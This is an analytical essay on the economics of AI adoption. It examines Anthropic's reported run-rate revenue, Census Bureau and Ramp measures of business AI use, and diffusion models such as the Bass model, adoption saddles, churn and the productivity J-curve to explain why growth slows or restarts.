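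The formula magnifies anything unusual in those 28 days. If one customer spends an extra $100 million on a one-time project, the run rate rises by $1.3 billion, even though that spending won't recur. Anthropic warns investors that holidays can move the figure, that no outside party has verified it, and that it can include sales to customers who the company later finds have broken its rules.

A run rate also assumes that sales will continue, but customers who pay by usage can cut their spending the next day without cancelling anything. Customers can also switch to a rival when a better model appears. According to Cape Fear Advisors, models that Anthropic had released in the six months to September 30 accounted for over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. So most of the revenue in a given run rate comes from products that may be out of date within the year.

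Anthropic's costs are less flexible, as Kahn (2026) emphasises in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's total commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, slightly more than four times third-quarter revenue. A revenue forecast that proved 30% too high would therefore harm Anthropic far more than it would a company that could cut its spending to match.

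A run rate also doesn't measure profit. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion, but it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, partly because it had to buy expensive computing power at short notice.

Companies also choose when to publish their run rates. Anthropic announced several of its figures alongside new funding or a large partnership, and a company has little reason to announce a flat month. Peers complains in *Anthropic's Revenue Growth Suggests OpenAI Is Overvalued* that monthly and annualized figures are not quite what investors need to know. Anthropic's S-1 partly solved this by adding recognized revenue for every quarter. For OpenAI, the public still depends mostly on leaks and occasional announcements.

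### Two forecasts for next year

Cape Fear Advisors extrapolated Anthropic's revenue over the next year from its history and got either about $82 billion or at least $193 billion. Both calculations start from the third quarter's $17.0 billion. If revenue keeps growing 47% a quarter, the next four quarters add up to $193 billion. If the growth rate keeps falling to about a third of its previous level each quarter, as it did in the third quarter, growth will be 15% in the next quarter, 5% in the one after and almost nothing by next summer. The four quarters then add up to $82 billion.

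Anthropic warns in its filing that run-rate growth will slow, possibly sharply, but the lower forecast already looks too low. Anthropic's run rate was $81 billion in October, so the company would bring in almost that much revenue over a year even if it stopped growing.

The latest monthly figures are too mixed to show how far above it revenue will be. From the end of July to the end of September, the run rate grew about 4.5% a month, or 14% a quarter, which is close to the first increase in the lower forecast. In October it grew 14%, a rate of 48% a quarter, which matches the higher forecast.

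## Has the use of AI levelled off?

While AI companies' revenue was growing rapidly in 2025, reports in June, September and December said that use by American companies had stopped growing or begun to fall. None of these pauses or declines lasted. The Census Bureau's survey for the two weeks to November 1, 2026 found that 25% of US businesses had used AI, up from about 17% a year earlier, and growth sped up for most of that year.

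### How the Census Bureau counts AI users

These figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which has included questions about AI since September 2023. The sample consists of about 1.2 million non-farm businesses with employees (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). The bureau splits them into six panels and sends the questionnaire to a different panel every two weeks, so each business receives it once every twelve weeks for a year. An average of six consecutive surveys therefore covers the whole sample once.

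Only about one business in ten answers the survey, but that still gives roughly 20,000 responses each time, according to the Federal Reserve note *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026). If AI users are more likely than others to reply, the estimated rate of AI use will be too high, but the trend should still be about right as long as that difference stays the same.

Each business reports whether it used AI in the last two weeks and whether it expects to use AI during the next six months. A firm where one clerk used a chatbot a single time counts the same as one that has rebuilt its whole operation around AI.

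Until November 2025 the bureau asked about AI "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that used ChatGPT only to write its advertisements should have answered no. On November 17 the bureau changed the wording to "in any of its business functions", so the same bakery should now answer yes. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, found that the rate was 10% in September, before the change, and 17.3% in November, after it. By Allen's calculation, reported use more than doubled in manufacturing and rose by about half in professional services.

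Hardly any of this increase was growth in use, so figures from before and after the change in wording shouldn't be treated as one series. Much of the difference between 10% in September 2025 and 24% in September 2026 came from a change of three or four words in the questionnaire, so the two figures don't show that use more than doubled in a year.

The bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order renamed the technology. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, quotes the new question, which asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", and worries that it might confuse people. So far the national rate has barely changed. It was 24.6% in the last survey with the old name, then 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

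### The decline of summer 2025

On September 7, 2025, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, published a chart of the bureau's data by firm size. He wrote that it was "starting to show a slowdown in AI adoption for large companies", meaning those with more than 250 employees. Tom's Hardware's *AI adoption rate is declining among large companies* put their adoption rate at about 13.5% in June and 12% at the end of August. In Fortune, Lichtenberg's *‘Human skills’ are at a premium again* (2025) put the peak at 14% and connected the fall to an MIT finding that 95% of generative AI pilots at large companies were failing.

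Chance could explain a good part of it. Large firms made up 2.2% of responses in late 2025, by Allen's count, or about 440 per survey. At a true rate of 13%, a survey of that size has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 1.6 points. Slok's chart showed averages of six surveys, which brings this down to 0.7 points, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of about 0.9. A fall of 1.5 to 2 points is therefore roughly two standard errors. That would be moderately good evidence if someone had picked out large firms in advance. But the chart had seven size groups, journalists wrote about the one that had fallen most, and they measured the fall from its peak. (The calculation is approximate, because it ignores the bureau's weighting and the firms that answered in both periods.)

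Use among all businesses kept rising, from 3.7% in September 2023 (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*) to 10% in September 2025. Lichtenberg gave 9.2% for the second quarter of 2025 and described it as the rate for large firms, but that doesn't fit with a peak of 14%. It is almost certainly the rate for firms of every size, since his starting figure is the same 3.7% that Tabarrok gives for all businesses.

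The old question also missed most of what large firms were doing with AI. About 12% of them answered yes in the summer of 2025, and about 30% did once the bureau asked about any business function. Knowledge at Wharton reports that 46% of senior leaders used generative AI daily in 2025, up more than ten percentage points from 2024, based on a Wharton survey of more than 800 leaders at companies with over 1,000 employees. That figure describes the leaders' own use of AI rather than its use in their companies' production, so the bureau's and Wharton's findings could both be right.

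Nobody knows whether the narrow measure would have kept falling, because the bureau stopped asking that question ten weeks after Slok's post. Willison redrew the chart with newer data and found that, under the broad wording, the rate for firms with 250 or more employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The rate rose in every smaller size group too.

### Two more plateaus

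The June and December reports used data from a different source, Ramp, a corporate card company that measures what share of its customers pay for an AI product each month. *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) reported in June that this share had flattened after rising for ten months.

Ramp's measure of business AI adoption then rose again. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025), published on November 19, reported a gain of 0.9 points to 44.8% in October. Three weeks later, Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines* (2025) reported 45% for November. Ramp raised the possibility that a bubble was popping, but added, "I'm not calling it yet." The share was 46.8% by January, which Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) called a new high. It reached 50.6% in April and 55.9% in September.

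So within three weeks, the same series was used to support one headline about acceleration and another about stagnation. From October 2025 to September 2026 it gained 11 points, an average of one point a month. At that rate, with some noise in each month's figure, an occasional flat month should be expected even if growth is steady.

### A year of the broader question

From December 2025 to early May 2026, the Census rate stayed between 17% and 20%, which could have been taken for a fourth plateau. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists every estimate since the change of wording. The table below averages these estimates in groups of six, so that each average covers all six panels.

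| Twelve weeks ending | Average share of US businesses using AI | Gain on the previous twelve weeks |
|---|---|---|
| January 25, 2026 | 17.9% | – |
| April 19, 2026 | 18.9% | 1.0 points |
| July 12, 2026 | 20.8% | 1.9 points |
| October 4, 2026 | 23.3% | 2.5 points |

The gains also grew in percentage terms, from 6% to 10% to 12%, so the line bends slightly upward even on a logarithmic scale. Four averages are limited evidence, but they rule out a plateau in 2026 about as firmly as a survey can.

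They also settle one row of the scorecard for Yang's claim. The rate rose from about 19% in mid-March to 23.8% in mid-September, a gain of less than five points, compared with as many as 19 in all the years before.

### What firms expected of themselves

The bureau asks businesses whether they expect to be using AI in six months. In *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (July 2026), Highfill and Samuels, economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates GDP, compared the share that expected to be using AI with the share that reported using it six months later. Adoption was slower than expected at first, then briefly faster than expected, and recently close to expectations. They call this pattern a learning curve.

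TechInformed gives figures from both ends of that curve. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, and it grew by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, over 20% expected to be using AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were. (The two-week estimates for that quarter average slightly less, about 20.4%.)

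The early miss was small in percentage points. Firms' plans implied that the rate would grow by a quarter, from 3.7% to 4.6%, but it grew by 14%, to about 4.2%, so the error was around half a point. A forecast of "no change" would also have missed by half a point, so firms' plans were no more accurate than assuming no growth. By late 2025 the plans were more accurate. "No change" from about 17.5% would have been too low by some three points, while firms were off by one point or less.

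The Bureau of Economic Analysis' headline result, in *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, is that expectations were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average. That is good when the actual rate is 20%, but when it is 5%, an error of 2 points is 40% of the actual figure.

Firms' expectations have been most useful around a turning point. Goldschlag noticed that the share of firms planning to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use was still growing at its old, slower rate. Growth in actual use sped up about six months later. Firms anticipated the change, though Highfill and Samuels found that they underestimated its size for a while.

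The forecast total can be accurate even if individual firms predict their own use of AI badly. If 4% of businesses plan to start using AI but never do, and a different 4% start without planning to, the errors cancel out. Accuracy also varied greatly by industry. Firms in finance and professional services, which were already among the heaviest users of AI, underestimated how much their use would grow in early 2026.

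Businesses' latest expectations of their AI use now look too low nationally, whereas those from 2023 were too high. Between December and early May, 20% to 23% of businesses expected to be using AI in six months, but 25% were using it by November 1. This is only one miss, and the bureau changed its wording in the meantime.

### From 18% to 78%

Around the end of 2025, careful measurements of how widely Americans used AI at work differed by a factor of more than four.

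| Source | What it counts | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by employment | The same, but each firm counts in proportion to its staff | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 41% |
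| Ramp | Ramp customers that paid for an AI product that month | November 2025 | 45% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, weighted by employment | Firms that use AI, according to their executives | November 2025 | 78% |

Weighting by employment matters because most American firms are tiny, but most American workers work for big ones. According to Allen's figures, firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms and employ 56% of the workforce. If all of them used AI and no other firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9% by firm and 56% by employment. Economists need the unweighted rate to know how many businesses have adopted AI, and the weighted rate to know how many people work for one that has.

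Allen thinks such differences in sampling and unit of analysis are the biggest reason the estimates vary. That is hard to accept given the weighted Census figure, which *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* published a month after his note. Weighting by employment raises the Census rate from 18% to 32%, which closes only 14 points of the 60-point gap with the executives' 78%.

More of the gap probably comes from who answers and how they interpret the question. About one in ten Census respondents don't know whether their business uses AI. Others may still have the old wording in mind and leave out minor uses. Executives know more about the whole company, but they may feel pressure to report that it is keeping up.

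The workers' figure is evidence that the Census answers are too low. If 41% of workers use AI for their jobs, then at least 41% work at firms where somebody uses AI. The Census rate of 32%, weighted by employment, is below this minimum. The two surveys don't cover quite the same people (the Census Bureau leaves out government, for example), but the most likely explanation is that many respondents don't count what employees do on their own. When the bureau asked separately whether workers used AI in their tasks, 23% of firms said yes, more than the 18% that reported using AI as a business. Weighted by employment, the figure for worker use was 41%, which only just reaches the minimum and would be correct only if every employee at those firms used AI.

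Ramp's data record payments, so they don't depend on people's memories or opinions. But its customers are not a random sample of American businesses, and a firm counts as an adopter if it buys a single $20 subscription. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) adds that card data miss free tools and AI features built into other software. These errors work in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out.

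Surveys of large organizations find the highest rates of AI use. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from last spring in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one function. More than a third of the respondents worked at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue, where it would be surprising if no department used AI.

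OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had 400 million weekly users in February 2025, 700 million that August and 900 million in February 2026. This count covers the whole world, consists mostly of non-paying users, and includes homework as well as office work, so it can't be used to check any rate in the table. Growth slowed from 75% in the first half-year to 29% in the second, when the Census rate had not yet accelerated.

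### More users, or more use per user?

All of these rates measure breadth, the number of people or firms that use AI at all. Depth is how much each of them uses it. Total use is the product of the two:

total use = number of users × average use per user

Either breadth or depth can stall while the other grows. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) reports that payments to nearly 20,000 AI businesses through Stripe, a payments company, rose 103% in the year to November 8, 2026. Over roughly the same year, the Census rate rose from 17.3% to 25.0%, a 45% increase. If all those payments had come from the firms in the Census survey, payments per firm using AI would have risen by about 40%, because 1.45 × 1.40 = 2.03. Stripe's figures also include consumers and foreign buyers, so this calculation is only illustrative, but it suggests that breadth and depth both contributed a lot.

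In April 2026, the share of Ramp customers paying Anthropic rose by 3.8 percentage points, while OpenAI's share fell by 2.9 points and the share paying for any AI rose by only 0.2 (VentureBeat, 2026). Nearly all of Anthropic's gain must have come from firms that were already buying AI. Neither company's figures alone would have shown that overall adoption had barely changed.

OpenAI's revenue run rate nearly doubled between August 2025 and the start of March 2026, while ChatGPT's weekly users rose by 29%.

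More workers used AI in 2025, but users were no more likely to use it daily. According to Allen, the Real-Time Population Survey found that the share of workers using generative AI at work rose from 31% to 41% in the year to November, while the share using it daily rose from 9% to 12%. Daily users therefore remained about 29% of all users. A Gallup survey of more than 22,000 workers, reported by KSL, also put daily use at 12% and found that nearly half used AI at least a few times a year.

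Most use of AI is still limited. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of their firms were using AI. The executives used it for an average of an hour and a half a week. Among American firms that use AI, 57% use it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper published this autumn, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

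A few firms spend far more on AI than the rest. PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) reports that the top 1% of companies spent that amount in July, more than 600 times what the typical company spent, which works out at about $12 per employee. The top 10% spent roughly $650. In a group of 100 equal-sized firms where one spent $7,400 per employee, nine spent $650 and ninety spent $12, the biggest spender would account for about half of the total. Ten more firms starting to use AI at the typical level would raise total spending by less than 1%, while a 10% increase in the biggest spender's budget would raise it by about 5%.

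Such concentration makes AI revenue fragile. Spending by Ramp's top 1% dipped in August 2026, just as the Census rate was rising at its fastest. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* suggests that spending dipped because many engineers take August off. Late transactions may also explain some of the dip. They had already raised the July figure from $7,400 to $8,000, and the first estimate for August may be missing similar payments.

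Spending is also a poor measure of how heavily firms use AI when prices change. AI companies bill business customers by the token, a fragment of a word, and Ramp found that the effective price of a million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68, a drop of 41%. A firm with a constant budget could buy 69% more tokens at the new price, so its use of AI could grow quickly while its bill, and its supplier's revenue, stayed flat.

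By autumn, spending was still growing, but more slowly. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that Ramp customers' AI spending reached a new peak in October, 1.65% above September's, a monthly rate that would compound to 22% over a year. Tedeschi's broader index grew at an annual rate of about 80% in the thirteen weeks to November 8, down from 140% a few months earlier.

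## Why does fast adoption slow down?

Growth in spending on a new product such as AI can slow for several reasons, and a forecaster needs to know which one applies. If nearly everyone who might want the product already has it, growth won't come back, but if the seller has run short of computing power, growth can resume within weeks of a new data centre opening.

### Running out of new users

The standard model of how a product spreads comes from the marketing scholar Frank Bass. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, assumed that people are more likely to buy something for the first time when more people already own it, and he tested the idea on eleven household durables. His equation is

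dN/dt = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

M is the number of people who will ever adopt the product and N is the number who already have, so M − N people are left. The first bracket is the rate at which each of them adopts. In it, the coefficient of innovation, p, covers adoption prompted by advertising or news, regardless of what others do. The coefficient of imitation, q, covers word of mouth. It is multiplied by N/M, the share of the market that has already adopted, so word of mouth adds nothing at launch and more as the product spreads. The result, dN/dt, is the number of new adopters per year.

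Researchers have since fitted the model to many products, and *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models* (Sultan, Farley and Lehmann, 1990) pooled 213 of these applications. Commonly quoted averages are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. In a market of 100 million people, those values give 3 million new adopters a year at launch. Once 20 million people have adopted, each of the other 80 million adopts at a rate of 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.106, giving 8.5 million new adopters a year. Once 80 million have adopted, the rate has risen to 0.334, but only 20 million people are left to adopt, so the number of new adopters falls to 6.7 million a year.

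New adoptions peak when N/M = 1/2 − p/(2q), or 46% of the market. This happens after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, or about 6.2.

| Year | Total adopters at end of year | New adopters during the year | Growth in total adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.5 million | 4.9 million | 138% |
| 4 | 23.3 million | 8.3 million | 55% |
| 6 | 43.9 million | 10.8 million | 33% |
| 7 | 54.9 million | 11.0 million | 25% |
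| 8 | 65.2 million | 10.3 million | 19% |
| 10 | 81.3 million | 7.2 million | 10% |

So the number of new users per year starts to fall when 54% of the market has yet to adopt. A falling percentage growth rate is a poor sign that potential users are running out, because it falls from the start, when almost everyone has yet to adopt. A better sign is a fall in the number of new users while the remaining non-users are at least as likely to adopt as before. In this example, non-users adopt at a rate of 20% a year at the peak and 33% a year when 80% of the market has adopted. If people were losing interest, that rate would fall.

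ChatGPT may be a real example of adoption slowing. Its weekly users rose by 300 million between February and August 2025, but by only 200 million in the next six months. These are net figures, however, so they could also mean that more people were leaving or choosing a rival. Calculating the adoption rate among non-users also requires a value for M, the eventual number of users, and *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* shows that estimates of the model's coefficients shift systematically as new data are added.

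The 6.2 years are only an illustration. The textbook chapter *Product Adoption and Diffusion* puts the average time to peak sales in developed countries at 16 years. Its average coefficients for those countries, p = 0.001 and q = 0.51, put the peak at about 12 years. Part of the gap between 12 and 16 years may come from the slow start that many products have. Muller and Peres point out in *Innovation Diffusion* that Bass assumed word of mouth begins at launch, whereas sales of American products introduced after the Second World War took six years on average to take off.

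Sales don't have to peak near the halfway point of adoption either. Muller and Peres cite research on networks in which a few people have a huge number of contacts. Once those people have adopted, sales can peak with as much as 75% of the eventual adopters still to come.

### Users who leave

Bass modelled first purchases of products such as television sets, and a household that bought one stayed in the count. Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn list this among the model's assumptions in *The Bass Model*, along with a market of fixed size. The assumption that buyers stay in the count doesn't fit subscriptions, which people can cancel.

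Suppose a service gains one million sign-ups and loses 10% of its users every month. When it has 5 million users, 500,000 leave each month, so it grows by 500,000. When it has 10 million, a million leave, and growth stops even though sign-ups haven't fallen. The service reaches 7.2 million users after a year and 9.2 million after two, by which time 24 million people have signed up. The ceiling is the number of monthly sign-ups divided by the monthly churn rate, so cutting churn to 5% or doubling sign-ups would raise it to 20 million.

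Churn alone doesn't stop exponential growth. If sign-ups grow 10% a month, the number of users will eventually grow 10% a month too, though there will be fewer of them than without churn. Churn limits growth once sign-ups stop rising, which happens when new users become scarce. In the Bass example, if 20% of users leave each year and former users are as easy to win over as people who never joined, the service levels off at 54 million users instead of 100 million.

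An analyst can detect churn by following everyone who joined in the same month and counting how many are still active later. Total sign-ups can't reveal churn because they don't fall when people leave. Ramp's customer data show a mild case of churn in April 2026, when the share of firms paying OpenAI fell, so more firms must have dropped it than taken it up.

Fast-growing revenue can hide heavy churn. The ninefold rise in spending by Anthropic's customers from a year earlier could have happened even if customers who accounted for 30% of the original spending had left, as long as the rest increased their spending thirteenfold. If the remaining customers' spending then levelled off, further departures would reduce the total.

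### An early peak, then a trough

Sales of some products drop long before the market is half full and recover years later. Goldenberg, Libai and Muller (2002), in *Riding the Saddle*, found this pattern in American consumer electronics and named it a saddle, after its shape on a chart. They counted a product if its sales fell at least 20% below an early peak (10% under a looser definition), stayed down for at least two years and later exceeded that peak. Between a third and a half of the 32 products qualified. *Getting a Grip on the Saddle*, by Chandrasekaran and Tellis, reports an average sales drop of 32% and an average trough of about five years.

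Goldenberg and his colleagues explained the saddle by dividing buyers into two groups. Early buyers like new technology for its own sake and tolerate high prices and missing features. Mainstream buyers want something cheap and reliable, and they listen to people like themselves more than to enthusiasts. Suppose early buyers buy 10 million units in year four, 6 million in year five and 2 million in year six, while the mainstream buys 1 million, 2 million and 4 million. Total sales fall from 11 million to 8 million to 6 million, even though mainstream sales double every year.

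The researchers also simulated such markets. More than half of the simulated products had a saddle when the two groups hardly communicated, but fewer than 5% did when people talked to the other group almost as much as to their own. A follow-up paper, *Blazing Saddles* (Goldenberg, Libai and colleagues, 2006), applied a two-group version of Bass's equation to seven products. The equation accounted for a drop in sales of personal computers, video recorders, video games and cordless phones. Sales of CD players and answering machines only slowed, and mobile phones had no clear saddle.

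Muller and Yogev (2006), in *When does the majority become a majority?*, found two groups of buyers in 26 of 35 electronics products. On average, mainstream buyers began to outnumber early ones when 16% of the market had adopted, but the figure ranged from 3% for colour televisions to 33% for CD players. Nobody had recorded who was an early buyer, so they inferred the groups from total sales. Their model had so many parameters that they had to set two in advance, which makes a good fit weaker evidence of two groups than it seems.

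Chandrasekaran and Tellis tested other explanations on ten products in 19 countries. Recessions helped explain drops in sales of kitchen and laundry appliances. German dishwasher sales, for example, peaked in 1973 and fell in the recession of 1974. For electronics, recessions made no measurable difference, but sales tended to drop at around the level of adoption where sales of the same product had dropped in other countries, which fits the two-group explanation. Sales of both kinds of product were also more likely to drop in years when the US patent office granted more, or more important, patents for them, perhaps because buyers were waiting for a better version. But for electronics, the patent measure also went with recoveries, so it can't predict on its own whether sales will rise or fall.

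Sales don't always recover after a drop. The 2002 study counted only troughs that ended, so it can't show how often sales recover. Chandrasekaran and Tellis also included troughs that hadn't ended, and found that sales had regained their old peak in 120 of 148 cases by the end of their data. Among electronics alone, the share was about 70%. Some of the rest may have needed more time, but video recorders in Portugal and Spain were already in decline.

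Saddles may also be getting milder. In *Adoption patterns over time*, Appel and Muller (2021) repeated the original study with newer data from the same source and found that saddles were fewer, shorter and shallower.

All these studies measured sales of devices. When sales of DVD players fall by 30%, the number of homes with one still rises, but more slowly. An AI service in a saddle would likewise keep gaining users, but fewer each month. A breakdown of new customers by type would show sign-ups falling among technology companies and rising among ordinary businesses. AI adoption among American businesses as a whole has shown no such dip over the past year. About 17% used AI in November 2025, close to Muller and Yogev's average of 16%, and growth then sped up. The comparison is rough because their figure is a share of eventual adopters, and nobody knows how many businesses will eventually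 use AI.

### Curiosity and low prices

Some early users try a product only out of curiosity and then stop using it. Meta's social network Threads attracted 100 million sign-ups in its first five days in July 2023, but had lost more than half of its users by the end of that month. If growth comes from novelty, each group of new users becomes less active week by week, and total use holds up only while new users keep arriving. Lasting adoption depends on whether this decline stops. Threads kept enough users to grow again, and two years later it had more than 400 million monthly users.

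Very fast adoption can put people off. Research on French and American baby names, described by Knowledge at Wharton, found that names that caught on faster were given to fewer children overall. Parents may avoid a name that looks like a fad. A company choosing accounting software has less reason to worry about fads, so this is weak evidence about AI.

Low prices also attract people who won't stay. In August 2017 the American company MoviePass cut its subscription to $9.95 a month. Members could see one film a day in cinemas, and MoviePass usually paid full price for the tickets, so it lost money on many members who went twice a month. It had more than 3 million subscribers by June 2018, but it ran out of cash in July, restricted the service and closed in September 2019.

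Selling cheaply at first can make sense. Muller and Peres explain that the first adopters are worth more to a company than later ones because they start the word of mouth. In one model they describe, the best price rises over time even if the cost of making the product falls by 90%. Early growth then includes customers who joined at a price the company planned to raise.

Bass and two colleagues later added price to the model. In the version that Lilien and colleagues set out, every 1% cut in price speeds up adoption by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 2 and the price falls by 20% a year, adoption runs at 1.4 times its normal speed. When the price stops falling, adoption returns to normal speed, even though the product is at its cheapest. Critics object that the price level should matter too, not only changes in it.

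In this version, if the price falls by the same percentage every year, the adoption curve has the same shape as in Bass's original model. A forecaster who fits the original model to such data is therefore assuming, perhaps without realising it, that the price cuts will continue. This is relevant to AI because the price that Ramp's customers pay per token has been falling quickly.

The clearest sign that growth depends on price is that growth changes when the price does, especially if customers whose older contracts kept them at the same price carry on as before. A seller's losses are another clue. Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was about 3% of its revenue, so a small price rise would have closed the gap if customers had kept buying as much. By that measure, Anthropic was far from MoviePass's position. But some subscribers' computing may still cost far more than they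 pay, which a company-wide average would not show.

### Limits on supply

On November 14, 2023, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, its paid service, because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. It reopened sign-ups a month later. Subscriber numbers would have looked flat during those weeks, even though people were waiting to subscribe.

A shortage can slow exponential growth abruptly. Suppose demand doubles every four months, a company's computing capacity doubles every twelve, and the company starts with four times the capacity it needs. After a year demand has grown eightfold and capacity has doubled, so the two are equal. Sales, which had been growing eightfold a year, can then only double each year, however many customers are waiting. On a logarithmic scale, the sales line bends sharply at that point, whereas an S-curve would flatten gradually.

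More efficient models ease the limit on computing capacity, as new data centres do. If a new model needs half as much computing for the same task, the company can serve twice as many customers with the same chips. But customers who were turned away may have moved to a rival by the time capacity grows, so demand won't always be there.

The signs of a capacity shortage are waiting lists, limits on use and firm or rising prices. A company that has run out of customers has spare capacity and a reason to cut prices. When Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, it had to buy expensive computing power at short notice, which is a sign of a shortage, but it also cut prices. It would have had little reason to do so if it had mainly been short of capacity, so a shortage probably explains only part of the slowdown.

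### Work that has to change first

A company can buy AI quickly, but it may need years to reorganise its work to benefit from it. When factories switched from steam to electricity, owners took about a generation to redesign their layouts to take advantage of the change. The benefits of computers were similarly delayed. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

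Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that most technologies that can change the whole economy require firms to design new processes, train staff and adapt software. This work costs money and produces something valuable, but national statistics mostly don't count the result as output. Measured productivity therefore dips at first and later rises faster than true productivity, in a curve shaped like a J.

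In a hypothetical firm, 100 workers make 100 units a year. The firm moves ten of them to redesigning the production process, so output drops to 90 units and measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year, all 100 workers use the new process, which makes each of them 15% more productive than before the redesign. Output rises to 115 units, and measured productivity rises by 28%. Because the statistics don't count the redesign work as output, they understate productivity in the first year and overstate the improvement in the second.

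To estimate these hidden investments, Brynjolfsson and his colleagues measured how far companies' stock market values exceeded the value of their recorded assets. In the version of their paper published in 2021, counting investments related to computers and software raises American productivity at the end of 2017 to 15.9% above the official figure. The method depends on share prices being about right. If investors are overexcited about a technology and create a bubble, the estimate of hidden investment will be too high.

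*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) offers more direct evidence from factories, using Census Bureau surveys of AI use in American manufacturing in 2017 and 2021. Plants that used more AI were less productive at first, with productivity 1.33% lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in the paper's index of AI use. These plants also held more unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut staff, so the early losses came from real disruption as well as a problem of measurement.

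A second method, meant to isolate cause and effect, gave a loss of 44%. That estimate applies only to plants whose decision to use AI depended on whether they had the expertise, and the researchers don't regard it as typical. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked. Early adopters that survived the dip later grew faster on average, but a manager deciding whether to adopt can't know if the plant will survive. Most of these factories also adopted AI before the current chatbots and coding agents, which take less effort to install than a system that inspects parts on a production line.

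The J-curve describes productivity and affects adoption only indirectly. An initial drop in productivity gives managers a reason to stop using AI, and gives rivals who hear about it a reason to wait. Many firms don't try AI at all. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, and that the barriers plants cited most were cost and the lack of a suitable use. More productive plants were no more likely to use AI than others.

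If the need to reorganise is slowing firms' use of AI, many firms should have AI but use it lightly, firms should use it more heavily the longer they have had it, and young firms should be ahead because they have fewer old routines. The first prediction is clearly true of American businesses today. A slowdown of this kind can also end suddenly, since growth doesn't require new customers. At the companies DX surveys, AI's share of merged code was almost flat over the winter and then nearly doubled in a quarter.

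### When a new product restarts growth

A better product can overcome any of these slowdowns. In 1987 John Norton and Frank Bass extended Bass's model to successive generations of a technology. Each generation has its own S-curve, and a later generation attracts users of the earlier one as well as people who never wanted the earlier one. According to Muller and Peres, the model works best if p and q stay the same across generations while the market grows. Most studies agree that p and q stay the same, though a few found that later generations spread faster. A better product is therefore more likely to increase the number of people who eventually adopt the technology than to change how quickly they do so.

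Suppose a second generation arrives after year ten of the earlier Bass example and appeals to another 200 million people. The number of new adopters per year had fallen from 11.0 million in year seven to 7.2 million in year ten. It rises to 12.7 million in year eleven and 16.0 million in year thirteen. A forecaster who correctly predicted in year ten that the first product's growth was ending would have been wrong to expect the same of the whole market.

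Coding agents did something similar for AI revenue in 2025 and 2026. A chatbot subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, so the number of people willing to pay it limits revenue. A coding agent can work for hours on one request, and many customers pay for the computing it uses, so one programmer can bring in far more revenue than a chatbot subscriber. Anthropic made its agent, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025 and reported in December that the product's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion. By February 2026 it was more than $2.5 billion, over twice the level at the start of the year. ChatGPT's user growth was slowing at the time, so a forecast of AI revenue based on it would have been much too low.

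Anthropic's total run rate rose from about $9 billion to $14 billion in the first weeks of 2026, and Claude Code supplied at least a quarter of the increase. Some of the rest came from other companies' coding tools that run on Anthropic's models, so coding as a whole contributed more, but the run rate alone doesn't show how much more.

A forecaster can defend almost any forecast by saying that a new S-curve will come along. No slowdown can prove this wrong, because the forecaster can call any slowdown the gap between two curves. Fitting curves to past revenue doesn't test the argument either. Each Bass curve has four adjustable numbers (a starting date, a ceiling, p and q), so three curves have twelve, enough to match a dozen revenue figures almost perfectly whatever caused them.

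The argument becomes testable when a forecaster names the product, the quantity and the date in advance. Someone might predict that AI agents for accounting will have a combined revenue run rate of $10 billion by the end of 2027. The seller would need to publish revenue by product, because revenue from the new product should start near zero and climb while sales of the older products slow. If sales of all the products speed up together, a price cut or new computing capacity is a more likely explanation.

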